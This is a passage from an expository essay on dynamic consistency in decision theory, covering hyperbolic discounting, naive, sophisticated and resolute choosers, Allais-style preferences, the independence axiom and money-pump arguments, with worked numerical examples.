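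If weights depend only on delay, this condition leads back to exponential discounting. If they depend on the calendar date, many other patterns are consistent. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, a reward at step t has weight t^(−β), with β above 1. With β = 2, a reward at step 3 has about 44% of the weight of one at step 2, while a reward at step 11 has about 83% of the weight of one at step 10. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but it never changes its mind, because at step 1 it already compared steps 10 and 11 just as it will at step 10.

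An agent that cares equally about all rewards up to a fixed final date is dynamically consistent, but one that always cares equally about the next ten steps, and not at all about anything later, is inconsistent because its horizon moves forward at every step.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A discount function doesn't determine what an inconsistent chooser will do. That also depends on whether she foresees her change of mind, and on whether she can resist it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three kinds of policy:

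- A *naive* policy always takes an action that begins some plan which is best from the present moment, with delays counted from now. It ignores the possibility that the chooser will later abandon that plan.
- A *sophisticated* policy always takes an action that is best from the present moment, given that the chooser will follow this same policy afterwards.
- A *resolute* policy is best at every point when delays are counted from the start. The chooser keeps the weights that she had when she made the plan.

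In their example, an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying gives a reward of −1. After buying, it can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it exercises, the benefits give a reward of 30 one step later.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | does not apply |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
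| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, but after buying it, the agent would rather go home. The naive chooser therefore buys the membership and never uses it, which is worth −1 as valued from the start. The sophisticated chooser predicts this and goes home at once, which is worth 0. The resolute chooser buys the membership and exercises, which is worth 1.

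The naive outcome is odd because the agent never chose it as a whole. At the start, the agent ranked "buy, then go home" last of the three plans. By the time it decides to go home, it has already bought. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973) remark in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* that naive behaviour, looked at afterwards, "makes no sense from any point of view".

The sophisticated chooser gives up something too, because she stays away from a gym she would like to use. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a less drastic kind of avoidance. Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a donut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes that route and ends up eating donuts. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route that avoids the temptation. If there were no other route,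 Beth might have to settle for donuts from the start, and would then go to the nearest donut shop.

With exponential discounting, these distinctions disappear. Skalse and Abate prove that the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are then the same, and are exactly the policies that are optimal in the ordinary sense. This is because counting delays from an earlier date only multiplies all future values by the same power of γ. If γ = ½, which gives a one-step delay the same weight as the hyperbolic function does, the full gym plan is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 at the start, so all three choosers go home. If γ = 0.9, it is worth 8.9, and all three exercise.

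Naivety can leave an agent with nothing. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but can collect only once. It cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. At every step, a naive agent prefers the slightly larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever and never collects. A resolute agent waits once and collects 2/3.

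Small inconsistencies, however, can't have such large effects. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss by the agent's weights at the first step, with rewards between 0 and 1. They show that the loss is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, plus a term for the distant future that can be made as small as one likes. This bound applies, for example, to an agent that discounts exponentially but can look only N steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the agent loses at most about 0.05, out of a maximum possible total of about 9. The bound can't be improved much in general, because they also construct cases in which the loss almost reaches it.

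### Tying one's own hands

Strotz thought that a person who notices the problem can respond in two ways. One is *consistent planning*, his term for the sophisticated chooser's approach of finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The other is *precommitment*, which means removing or penalizing a future option.

The gym-goer has a reason to pay for precommitment. If a contract forced her to exercise, buying the membership would be worth 1 at the start instead of −1. Without the contract, her best option is to go home at once for 0, so she would pay up to 1 for the contract. A fine for going home would also work. Once she is in the gym, exercising is worth −1, so a fine of 2 is enough to make her stay, and she never has to pay it.

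Strotz saw precommitment in savings clubs with low rates of return, and in his own decision to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. He thought the puzzle was why people don't precommit more often, and his explanation was that a person who is uncertain about her future tastes and opportunities will also pay to keep her options open.

In *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015), the "pre-committed" agent uses some commitment mechanism to force her future selves to follow the plan. Such an agent exercises because she has changed the decision problem. A resolute agent exercises even though she has no contract and could go home without paying a fine. The two get the same result in the gym example, but resolute choice is much harder to explain.

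### Which recursion does each chooser satisfy?

Backward induction still works for a sophisticated chooser, but she has to keep more than one number for each state. Let Uₙ(s) be the value, as judged now, of being in state s in n steps' time and following policy π from there. Then

Uₙ(s) = d(n) r(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Uₙ₊₁(s′),

and the policy chooses the action that maximises

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) U₁(s′).

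The first formula gives the value of a state from a distance, and the second predicts what the chooser will do when she gets there. Evans and colleagues use a recursion of this form for agents that usually, but not always, take the better action. Their naive agent differs from the sophisticated one only in how it predicts a choice n steps ahead. It assumes that its future self will still apply the weights for a delay of n, whereas the sophisticated agent knows that its future self will apply the weights for a delay of zero.

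In the gym state, the relevant numbers are as follows.

| Continuation from the gym | U₀, judged on arrival | U₁, judged one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise, then enjoy | −1 | −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 |

The sophisticated chooser uses U₀ to predict that she will go home, then uses the U₁ of going home to value the purchase at −1 + 0 = −1. In Bellman's equation, the continuation with the highest value on arrival also has the highest value one step earlier, so a single maximisation both predicts the choice and values it. Here, going home ranks highest on arrival but not when judged from the start.

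The gym example violates Pitis's relation from the previous section, which requires the value of buying and then following some continuation to equal R plus γ times the value of that continuation in the gym, with γ positive. Going home gives −1 = R + γ × 0, so R = −1. Exercising gives 1 = −1 + γ × (−1), so γ = −2. Because γ is negative, the replacement argument fails, and improving the remainder of the plan makes the whole plan worse. Switching from exercising to going home raises the value of the remainder from −1 to 0 but lowers the value of the whole plan from 1 to −1.

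Other models need a similar change. In *Me, myself and I*, Hernández and Possamaï (2021) study sophisticated agents in continuous-time problems where Bellman's principle fails. They treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a policy that no self wants to depart from when its turn comes. They prove that an equilibrium satisfies what they call an extended dynamic programming principle. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) likewise finds an equation for the equilibrium value that resembles the continuous-time Bellman equation. In both cases, the solution is a plan that the chooser will carry out, but by her present standards it may be worse than another plan that she would abandon.

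The resolute chooser, by contrast, satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation if the state includes a clock. Let B(s, n) be the best value obtainable from state s at step n, using the weights from the start:

B(s, n) = maxₐ [ d(n) r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) B(s′, n + 1) ].

In the gym example, B(gym, 1) = max(0, 2) = 2 and B(start, 0) = max(0, −1 + 2) = 1. The resolute chooser in effect replaces weights that depend on delay with weights that depend on the calendar date, which Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows.

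A resolute agent needs to track how much time has passed since it started. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent reaches a state where it can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts there, the discounted values are 2 and 3/2, so a resolute agent takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, they are 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3. Naive and sophisticated agents can ignore elapsed time in problems with a limited number of steps, because they always count delays from the present.

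### Ties, mixtures and extra options

A sophisticated chooser can't break ties arbitrarily, as an ordinary optimal policy can, because two continuations that are equally good on arrival may not have been equally good one step earlier. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or move to a junction, where it can take 1 immediately or 2 one step later. With the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), both options at the junction are worth 1 when the agent arrives, but from the start the first is worth 1/2 and the second 2/3.

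If the agent will wait for the 2, moving to the junction is worth 2/3, and it should go. If it will take the 1, moving is worth 1/2, the same as stopping, so it may stop. Both policies are sophisticated, but they have different value functions, with values of 2/3 and 1/2 at the start. Tossing a coin between the two policies' actions in each state produces a policy that is not sophisticated. The coin toss at the junction makes moving there worth 7/12, which is more than the 1/2 from stopping, so the agent should always move, but this policy stops at the start half the time.

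Skalse and Abate get a unique value function by requiring the agent to choose with equal probability among tied actions. This convention is convenient, but the agent's preferences don't require it. Lattimore and Hutter also find several sophisticated policies in their waiting example. The agent can collect at odd-numbered steps, which gives it 1/2, or at even-numbered steps, which gives it 2/3, and each policy makes sense if the agent expects to follow it later. They see the need to choose between equilibria as a further reason to prefer consistent weights.

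Sometimes a sophisticated chooser has to randomise. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can start a long project that pays 100 after 29 steps, which is worth 100/30 = 3.33 now. Or it can take a treat worth 1 and, with probability 0.99, face the same choice again two steps later. If it expects to start the project next time, taking one treat first is worth about 4.1, so it puts the project off. If it expects to take the treat every time, doing so is worth only about 3.0, so it should start the project now. Neither always starting nor always taking the treat is therefore sophisticated. If the agent must follow the same policy each time it faces the choice, its only sophisticated policy is to start the project with some probability between zero and one.

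Strotz argued for a simpler description, in which a consumer who plans consistently behaves like an exponential discounter whose weights always fall at the initial rate of the consumer's true discount function. For the discount function 1/(1 + t), this would give γ = e⁻¹, or about 0.37. His calculation was for continuous time, and he noted that a version with separate decisions in each period looked more complex.

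The gym example shows that no such substitute works in general when choices come in discrete steps. Suppose the gym locks its doors, so that anyone who buys a membership has to exercise. The sophisticated chooser compares 0 with 1 and buys. If the doors are open, she goes home without buying. An exponential discounter would never pick "buy, then go home", since it is worth −1 at any discount rate. Removing that option therefore can't change what an exponential discounter chooses, but it does change what the sophisticated chooser does. Lattimore and Hutter prove a related result with a two-branch problem in which the sophisticated policy isn't optimal for any single set of weights, exponential or otherwise.

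### The case for being resolute

The philosopher Ned McClennen argued that resolute choice is a better policy than sophisticated choice. According to *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000), his argument rests on the fact that others can exploit sophisticated choosers in various ways. A resolute chooser also looks ahead, but she does so to survey all the outcomes she could reach and pick a path to one she judges worth choosing. She then takes each step on that path.

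In the gym example, this policy is worth 1 and sophistication is worth 0, using the agent's weights at the start. Once the agent is in the gym, however, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so a resolute agent does worse by the standards it has at that moment. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and doubted that anyone could say whose preferences should decide.

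The resolute chooser has one good reply, which is that she wants to exercise at every time before the visit and disagrees only when she is standing in the gym. Seen from n steps before the visit, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −16/(1 + n) + 30/(2 + n), which is negative when n = 0 and positive for every larger whole number. Strotz similarly suggested trusting a person to divide resources between future dates as long as none of them was close, and he worried most about choices that bring immediate satisfaction but leave the person worse off later. This is a reason to give the earlier preferences more authority, although someone who thinks that only present preferences matter need not accept it.

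Even if resolute choice is better, an agent may not be able to carry it out. When the time comes, she is free to go home and would rather do so. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's answer was that adopting a plan changes how she later evaluates her options. Once she has decided to exercise, she comes to regard exercising as the better choice. McClennen later added that adopting the plan may make it impossible for her to depart from it, or that she may have a higher-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs her wish to go home. He expected the right account to combine all three explanations, but admitted that he had not found one that fully satisfied him.

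These explanations make resolute choice easier to understand, but they also make it look less like a rival theory of rational choice. If deciding to exercise makes her prefer exercising, she isn't acting against her preferences when she exercises. Her preferences depend on which plan she adopted, and one could record that plan in the state, just as the indebted farmer recorded her first sale. If she can no longer depart from the plan, her position is close to that of someone who has signed a contract.

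Rabinowicz treats resolute choice as a separate policy because a resolute agent "is not a robot" but makes a new decision at every step, with a real chance to turn back each time. He therefore rejects the objection that if an agent can simply choose a course of action and follow it, the decision tree should show that as one more option at the start.

Rabinowicz's own objection is that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. The ability to bind oneself by a decision is a kind of self-control that is often useful. People have it to different degrees, usually find it easier to exercise over short periods, and can improve it with training. But Rabinowicz argues that if an agent makes each decision at a particular time, the rationality of that decision depends on her beliefs and values at that time. A gym-goer who lacks self-control can take this into account and stay home without making a mistake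 in her reasoning.

Rabinowicz thinks that the successive selves of one person are in much the same position as a married couple with shared savings, each of whom can spend the money independently. If the spouses disagree, they can end up with a loss that neither would have chosen, though each decided rationally. Better coordination would help them, but one can't call either of them irrational for lacking it.

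The comparison is weaker in one respect, because one person's selves come in a fixed order and each inherits the plans of the one before. Rabinowicz accepts that people are by nature planners and that planning takes some unity over time, but he denies that it takes very much. This seems right in the gym example, where the later self has something to gain by going home. McClennen's argument is stronger when every self would prefer an outcome that resolute choice could have reached, because then no self gains from failing to coordinate.

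### Wise choice

Rabinowicz proposes a compromise that he calls *wise choice*. The agent picks the best of all the plans that she expects she would carry out if she adopted them. A sophisticated chooser also predicts her own behaviour, but she assumes that her earlier resolutions will not affect it. She accepts *separability*, the requirement that a choice depend only on what lies ahead. A wise chooser allows that what she later does may depend on what she resolved to do.

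In the gym example, a wise agent who expects to keep a resolution to exercise should buy the membership, for a payoff of 1. If she knows that her resolutions don't last, she should go home, for a payoff of 0. The same rule recommends different actions to people with different amounts of self-control. Rabinowicz regards both as rational.

The rule assumes she knows which plans she would carry out, but most people are less sure of themselves. If she would keep her resolution with probability q, buying the membership is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 at the start, so she should buy it if she thinks she is more likely than not to exercise.

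A wise chooser also needs only to predict her future choices; she doesn't have to believe they will be rational. Backward induction, as Rabinowicz describes it, assumes that each later choice will be rational by the standards the agent has at that time. If the gym-goer expects to exercise out of stubbornness, even though she thinks that is a poor reason, she should still buy the membership.

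## Must a chooser who violates expected utility be dynamically inconsistent?

The gym-goer's preferences changed because the drawbacks and benefits of exercise drew closer. A chooser may also abandon a plan for a reason unrelated to delay if she doesn't maximise *expected utility*. Maximising expected utility means ranking options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. If she doesn't do this, learning how a chance event turned out can by itself reverse her preference between making a plan and carrying it out. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether such a chooser has to be inconsistent.

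### The Allais choices

The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to choose between lotteries L1 and L2, and also between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| L3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| L4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

According to Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, the most common pattern is to prefer L1 to L2 and L3 to L4. No expected-utility maximiser can do this. If u(x) is the value of receiving x million dollars, preferring L1 to L2 requires

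0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

while preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite inequality.

Other rules do allow both choices. Suppose a chooser values a lottery at

w(chance of at least $1 million) + 0.15 × w(chance of $5 million), with w(p) = p/(2 − p).

This is a *rank-dependent* rule, which transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Under this rule, a drop from certainty to a 99% chance lowers a gamble's value more than three times as much as a drop from 11% to 10%. L1 is worth 1 and L2 about 0.988, while L3 is worth about 0.0605 and L4 about 0.0582, so she makes both common choices.

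### Raiffa's urn

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the Allais choices into a two-stage problem. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the chooser will draw one at random at 9:00. If it is orange, she gets a prize Q. If it is white, she chooses at 9:05 between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 she has to announce which she would choose.

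Suppose Q is $0. Planning to gamble gives her a 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 chance of $5 million, which is L3, and planning to take the million gives her L4. She prefers L3, so she announces that she will gamble. But once she draws a white ball, the million is worth 1 to her and the gamble only 1.15 × w(10/11), or about 0.958, so she now prefers the million.

Someone else with the Allais preferences might still want the gamble at 9:05, but she will break her plan if Q is $1 million. The two plans are then equivalent to L1 and L2, so she announces that she will take the sure million, then switches to the gamble after drawing a white ball. Because the options at 9:05 are the same whatever Q is, anyone with the Allais preferences who always chooses between them in the same way must break her plan in one of the two versions of the problem.

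### From the reversal to independence

The Allais choices violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which is better. L1 and L2 are the sure million and the gamble mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, and L4 and L3 are the same two options mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. The argument that a consistent chooser must satisfy the axiom uses these premises:

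- **Ordering.** She can rank all lotteries, with ties allowed, and her ranking contains no cycles.
- **Separability.** When she reaches a choice, she decides as she would if that choice were the whole problem. Many economists call this premise *consequentialism*.
- **Dynamic consistency.** She still prefers her original plan when its later steps come due.
- **Reduction of compound lotteries.** She treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.
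- **Unrestricted domain.** The other premises hold in every decision tree that one could build from the outcomes, as long as each chance branch has a positive probability.

Suppose she prefers A to B in a straight choice. By separability, she also prefers A after drawing a white ball. By dynamic consistency, she prefers the plan "A if white" to the plan "B if white" before the draw. By reduction, she therefore prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and Q otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. Since one can build such a tree for any A, B, Q and positive p, she satisfies the independence axiom. If she also satisfies the continuity axiom from Pitis's list, she is an expected-utility maximiser.

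The argument requires positive probabilities because plans that differ only in an impossible case give identical lotteries. If it applied to a white ball with probability zero, it would imply that every A is exactly as good as every B.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, proved a more general result from differently arranged premises. He required that the same consequences be acceptable in any two trees that offer the same achievable consequences, and that behaviour in the rest of a tree match behaviour in an identical tree starting there. Together with the unrestricted domain, these conditions imply both ordering and independence. Hammond calls the first condition "consequentialism" and the second "consistency", but others use "consequentialism" for the second.

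Hammond requires a chooser's moves to lead to consequences she would have chosen from everything available at the start. The chooser who drew a white ball and took the million fails this test, since she ends up with L4 when she could have had L3. Hammond does not require her to keep her plans. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), a later version of the argument, he calls inconsistency between plans irrelevant, because only the next move at each point counts as behaviour.

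The ordering that Hammond derives is more controversial than it looks. Under his rule, at least one option must always be acceptable, and two acceptable options count as tied. The farmer with a range of probabilities for a dry summer found both options acceptable when she chose between renting out the field and planting barley, and again when she chose between barley and beans, but she rejected beans when she could rent out the field. If two acceptable options are tied, her ties are not transitive, so she violates the conditions without having the Allais preferences.

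*Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) derives independence without reduction, the premise that may seem easiest to reject. *Folding back*, or rolling back, means backward induction. In the paper's example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the tree with the weather first or the crowd first.

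If the vendor folds back the tree in which she learns the weather first, her ranking of possible profits on warm days can't depend on her profits on cold days. If she folds back the tree in which she learns the crowd size first, her ranking of profits with a big crowd can't depend on her profits with a small one. If both trees must give the same rankings, both restrictions apply, and a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman implies that her profits in one event can't affect her ranking of profits in any other. This is a form of independence that doesn't require known probabilities. A chooser who rejects it but always folds back must therefore care about the order in which she learns about the weather and the crowd.

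### Risks that came to nothing

All these theorems show that certain premises can't hold together for a chooser with the Allais preferences, but they don't determine which premise she should reject. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) argues that she should reject separability, because someone who has never ranked lotteries separably has no reason to start doing so partway through a decision tree.

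On Machina's view, a risk that the chooser ran but that didn't materialize is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still matter to what she wants next. At 9:05 she keeps the 89% chance of Q in her calculation, even though she knows she drew a white ball. If Q was nothing, she compares 0.0605 with 0.0582 and takes the gamble. If Q was $1 million, she compares 0.988 with 1 and takes the million. She made the same comparisons at 8:55, so she keeps her plan in both versions.

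*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) recounts Machina's best-known illustration, in which a mother has one gift and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift. If her preferences were separable, she would have to agree, and after the next toss the loser could ask again. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

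The mother's refusal is clearly reasonable, but it isn't clear that she violates separability. One could describe the outcome as "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss", which differs from "Abigail gets the gift because her mother picked her". The mother then cares only about outcomes that are still possible, and a second toss would add nothing. Hammond's framework requires this kind of description, since anything that ought to affect the decision has to be part of a consequence. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate has mostly been about attitudes to risk and ambiguity, although similar questions arise for fairness.

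The Allais chooser can be treated the same way if getting nothing would feel worse after she had turned down a certain million. "Nothing, with regret" is then a different outcome from plain "nothing", and her choices no longer violate independence. But if an analyst can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, independence no longer rules anything out. The hard case is a chooser who says she would feel no different but still bases what she does with a white ball on the value of an orange one.

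The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the Allais choices himself, came to regard them as a mistake. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. If he already had the car, he would not pay $93.85 for the radio. Similarly, 10% and 11% look almost equal, but 10/11 and certainty do not. Savage's comparison gives a chooser reason to trust her choice at 9:05 over her announcement at 8:55, but only if she agrees on reflection that the larger total was distorting her judgment.

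McClennen also gave up separability. He divided Hammond's argument into conditions on reduction, dynamic consistency and separability, plus the requirement that choosing step by step give the same result as picking a complete plan in a single choice. His resolute chooser, discussed in the previous section, gives up only separability. Lotito treats her as essentially the same as Machina's chooser because they make the same moves, but their motives differ. Machina's chooser still wants the gamble at 9:05, all things considered, so she needs no self-control. McClennen's chooser would take the million if she faced the choice afresh, but she takes the gamble because she resolved to.

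McClennen's own example uses preferences that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied. A chooser prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but she also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She can enter a draw that gives her a 34% chance to choose between the first two options and otherwise gives her nothing. Or she can take a ticket for the same draw that pays $2,401 if she would have had the choice and $1 otherwise.

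The naive chooser enters the draw planning to go for $2,500 but takes the $2,400 if she gets the choice. She ends up $1 worse off than with the ticket, however the draw turns out. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the ticket, although she would prefer the 33% chance of $2,500. The resolute chooser enters the draw and goes for the $2,500 as planned.

### A recursion on the remaining tree

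Machina's answer keeps plans consistent, but a Bellman recursion based only on the remaining tree can then fail to find the best plan. When Q is nothing, the recursion selects the million after a white ball, because its value of 1 exceeds the gamble's 0.958. Working back to the start gives w(0.11) × 1, or 0.0582, although the plan to gamble is worth 0.0605. The replacement argument also fails, because switching from the gamble to the million raises the value of the remainder but lowers the value of the whole plan.

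The indebted farmer solved a similar problem by recording what her first sale had brought in. Here the chooser has drawn a white ball whether Q is nothing or $1 million, so her state has to include past events and also what an orange ball would have brought her and how likely an orange ball was. If an orange ball would also have led to a choice, she needs to know what she would have chosen there.

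Without separability, backward induction is hard to start, because the best choice on each branch depends on the choices made on the others. With ten possible colours and two options after each, backward induction takes ten comparisons at the last stage, whereas a chooser without separability may have to compare all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans.

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, offers a way to avoid much of this work. He assigns several sets of probabilities to the events and uses ordinary dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest expected gain under each. He then works backwards through those plans only, using the chooser's real preferences to select among them. The result is never *dominated*, meaning that no other available plan does at least as well in every event and better in some. But it may not be the plan she likes best, and the procedure can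 fail if there is a set limit on what she will later give up to keep to the plan.

An agent that computes an ordinary value V(s) from what can follow s accepts separability with respect to its state. It can use Machina's defence only if that state includes the risks it ran earlier.

### Folding back without independence

LaValle and Wapman (1986), in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!*, concluded that independence is necessary to analyse decision trees recursively. Hazen (1987) replied in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?* that most such analyses are proper without it. He rejected converting the tree into a single choice among complete strategies.

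The urn shows how both could be right. If the chooser values the plan to gamble by folding back, one stage at a time, she gets w(0.11) × 0.958, or about 0.0558. If she first combines the probabilities into one lottery, she gets 0.0605. LaValle and Wapman proved that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only under independence. Hazen argues that they don't need to agree. A chooser who gives up reduction can accept 0.0558 as the true value of the two-stage plan, and then she prefers the plan to take the million at both 8:55 and 9:05.

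Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, make this option more precise. They impose their conditions only on the tree the chooser faces, with its events in a fixed order. They ask which theories can describe both her stage-by-stage valuations and her valuations of complete strategies in that tree.

The *multiple priors* theory does best. Its chooser ranks options by their lowest expected utility, as the farmer did under Γ-maximin. The farmer ran into trouble when she also held a contract. Sarin and Wakker avoid this by letting the chooser's set of probability distributions include every combination of the probabilities she considers possible at the separate chance points. The overall expected utility is then an average of the expected utilities at the later points, with no negative weights. The worst case for the whole strategy therefore includes the worst case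 at each later point, so folding back finds the strategy's worst case.

Other theories leave less room to depart from expected utility. A rank-dependent chooser can depart from it only at the last stage, so the rule used here for the urn doesn't qualify, because it applies w at both stages. Theories that always rank a mixture of two lotteries between them can depart from expected utility only at the first stage. *Weighted utility*, a special case of these theories, can't depart from it at all.

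### What each premise costs to give up

According to Etchart-Vincent's summary of the theory, a chooser who satisfies ordering, continuity, reduction and separability is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies independence. Allais preferences violate independence, so someone who keeps them must give up dynamic consistency or at least one of the other four conditions. The table shows what she does with the urn when Q is nothing.

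| What she gives up | At 8:55 and 9:05 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency, without foreseeing it | Plans the gamble, takes the million | She can end up with less than another plan would have paid in every event |
| Dynamic consistency, while foreseeing it | Plans and takes the million | She will pay to bind herself to the gamble |
| Separability | Plans and takes the gamble | She has to keep track of what might have happened |
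| Reduction | Plans and takes the million | She cares how many stages a lottery has |
| The Allais preferences | Plans and takes the same option, whatever Q is | She gives up choices that most people make |

The sophisticated chooser always does what she planned, but she can still make a dominated choice. Suppose someone offers to lock in the gamble at 8:55 for a small fee, payable whichever ball she draws. Without the lock-in, she expects to take the million, so her plan is worth 0.0582. The locked-in gamble is worth 0.0605 less a little for the fee, so she pays. This choice is dominated because she could have refused the offer and gambled anyway. Jaffray describes a similar case in which the probabilities are unknown.

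Lotito counts this chooser as dynamically consistent, because she carries out the plan she adopts, and says she gives up reduction instead. Etchart-Vincent counts her as inconsistent, because the plan she adopts isn't the one she likes best. The offer to lock in the gamble helps to separate the two cases. A chooser who has really given up reduction values the two-stage gamble at only 0.0558, so she would refuse to pay to lock it in. But she would pay to replace it with a single draw with the same overall probabilities, even though none of her decisions depended on the difference.

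That preference is odd, but not obviously irrational, since people may care when they learn the outcome of a risk. Still, it makes the premise harder to accept for anyone who thinks timing shouldn't matter in itself. In *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei find a similar conflict in standard models of choice over time. In general, these models can't combine consistency, indifference to when risk resolves, and attitudes to risk that are separate from attitudes to time. For a common investment problem, Kubler, Selden and Wei find conditions that allow all three, and show that reasonable departures from those conditions can produce surprisingly small inconsistencies.

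Etchart-Vincent thinks that giving up separability is the best choice for an ideally rational person, but not necessarily for an actual one. It protects the chooser from dominated plans, but it makes plans harder to compute and, on McClennen's version, harder to carry out. The few experiments she cites suggest that people mostly keep separability instead. After a chance event, their decisions tend to depend only on what lies ahead, and they systematically depart from their plans.

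## When does a money pump work against a chooser who foresees it?

Before day 1, the farmer with the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t) prefers 16 on day 2 to 10 on day 1, but on day 1 she prefers the 10. Suppose she already holds the merchant's promise to pay her 10 on day 1.

### Swapping a promise and swapping it back

On day 0, the merchant offers to replace this promise with one of 16 on day 2, for a fee of 0.1. The new promise is worth 5.33 to her and the old one 5, so if she is naive, she pays. On day 1, he offers to change it back for another 0.1. The 16 is now worth 8 to her, while 10 at once is worth 9.9 after the fee. She pays again and has what she started with, minus 0.2, which is a sure loss because nothing here depends on chance.

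A sophisticated farmer turns down the first swap because she knows she would later pay to reverse it. Accepting would still leave her with 10 on day 1, minus 0.1 on day 0 and another 0.1 on day 1. On day 0 that is worth 5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 4.85, which is less than the 5 she has if she declines. She doesn't need to be certain that she would swap back. Accepting gains her 0.23 if she keeps the 16 and loses her 0.15 if she swaps back, so she declines if she thinks the chance of swapping back is above about 61%.

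Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives a similar example with consumption instead of promises. A consumer has 3 units of goods for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The benefit of each day's consumption is its logarithm, and she always gives later days half the weight of the present one. A trader first offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units instead. She accepts because she wrongly expects to be happy with an even split of the last two days. On the second day, she trades the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. Each offer is just good enough by her standards at the time, but she ends up with less on every day than she had at the start. A sophisticated consumer loses nothing, because the trader's best offer to her is the goods she already has.

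The trader must also be the only one making offers. If traders compete, Laibson's naive consumer gets 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units from the first trade and 3, 2 and 1 from the second, so she ends up with what she started with. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she has, even if she is wrong about her future behaviour. Their proof assumes that she values consumption at each date separately and adds up the values.

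### Preferences that form a cycle

The farmer's preferences change with time, but a chooser with fixed preferences can also be vulnerable to a money pump if those preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells a classic example, set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Salary |
|---|---|
| Full professor | $5,000 |
| Associate professor | $5,500 |
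| Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic he is hiring cares more about rank when two salaries are $500 apart, and more about money when they are $1,000 apart. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. She starts with the full professorship. For $20, the dean lets her swap it for the assistant post. For another $20 she can swap that for the associate post, and for a third $20 she can have the full professorship back. She likes each new contract better than the one she gives up, and she ends where she began, $60 poorer. (Assume from here on that the fees never reverse her preferences, however many she has already paid.)

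Many philosophers came to think that foresight would block this pump, since someone who can see where the trades lead will stop trading partway through. Rabinowicz once argued for this view. If the dean stops making offers as soon as she refuses one, backward induction from the last offer gives the following result.

| Offer | If she refuses, she ends up with | If she accepts, she ends up with | Her choice |
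|---|---|---|---|
| Associate to full | associate, less $40 | full, less $60 | accept |
| Assistant to associate | assistant, less $20 | full, less $60 | refuse |
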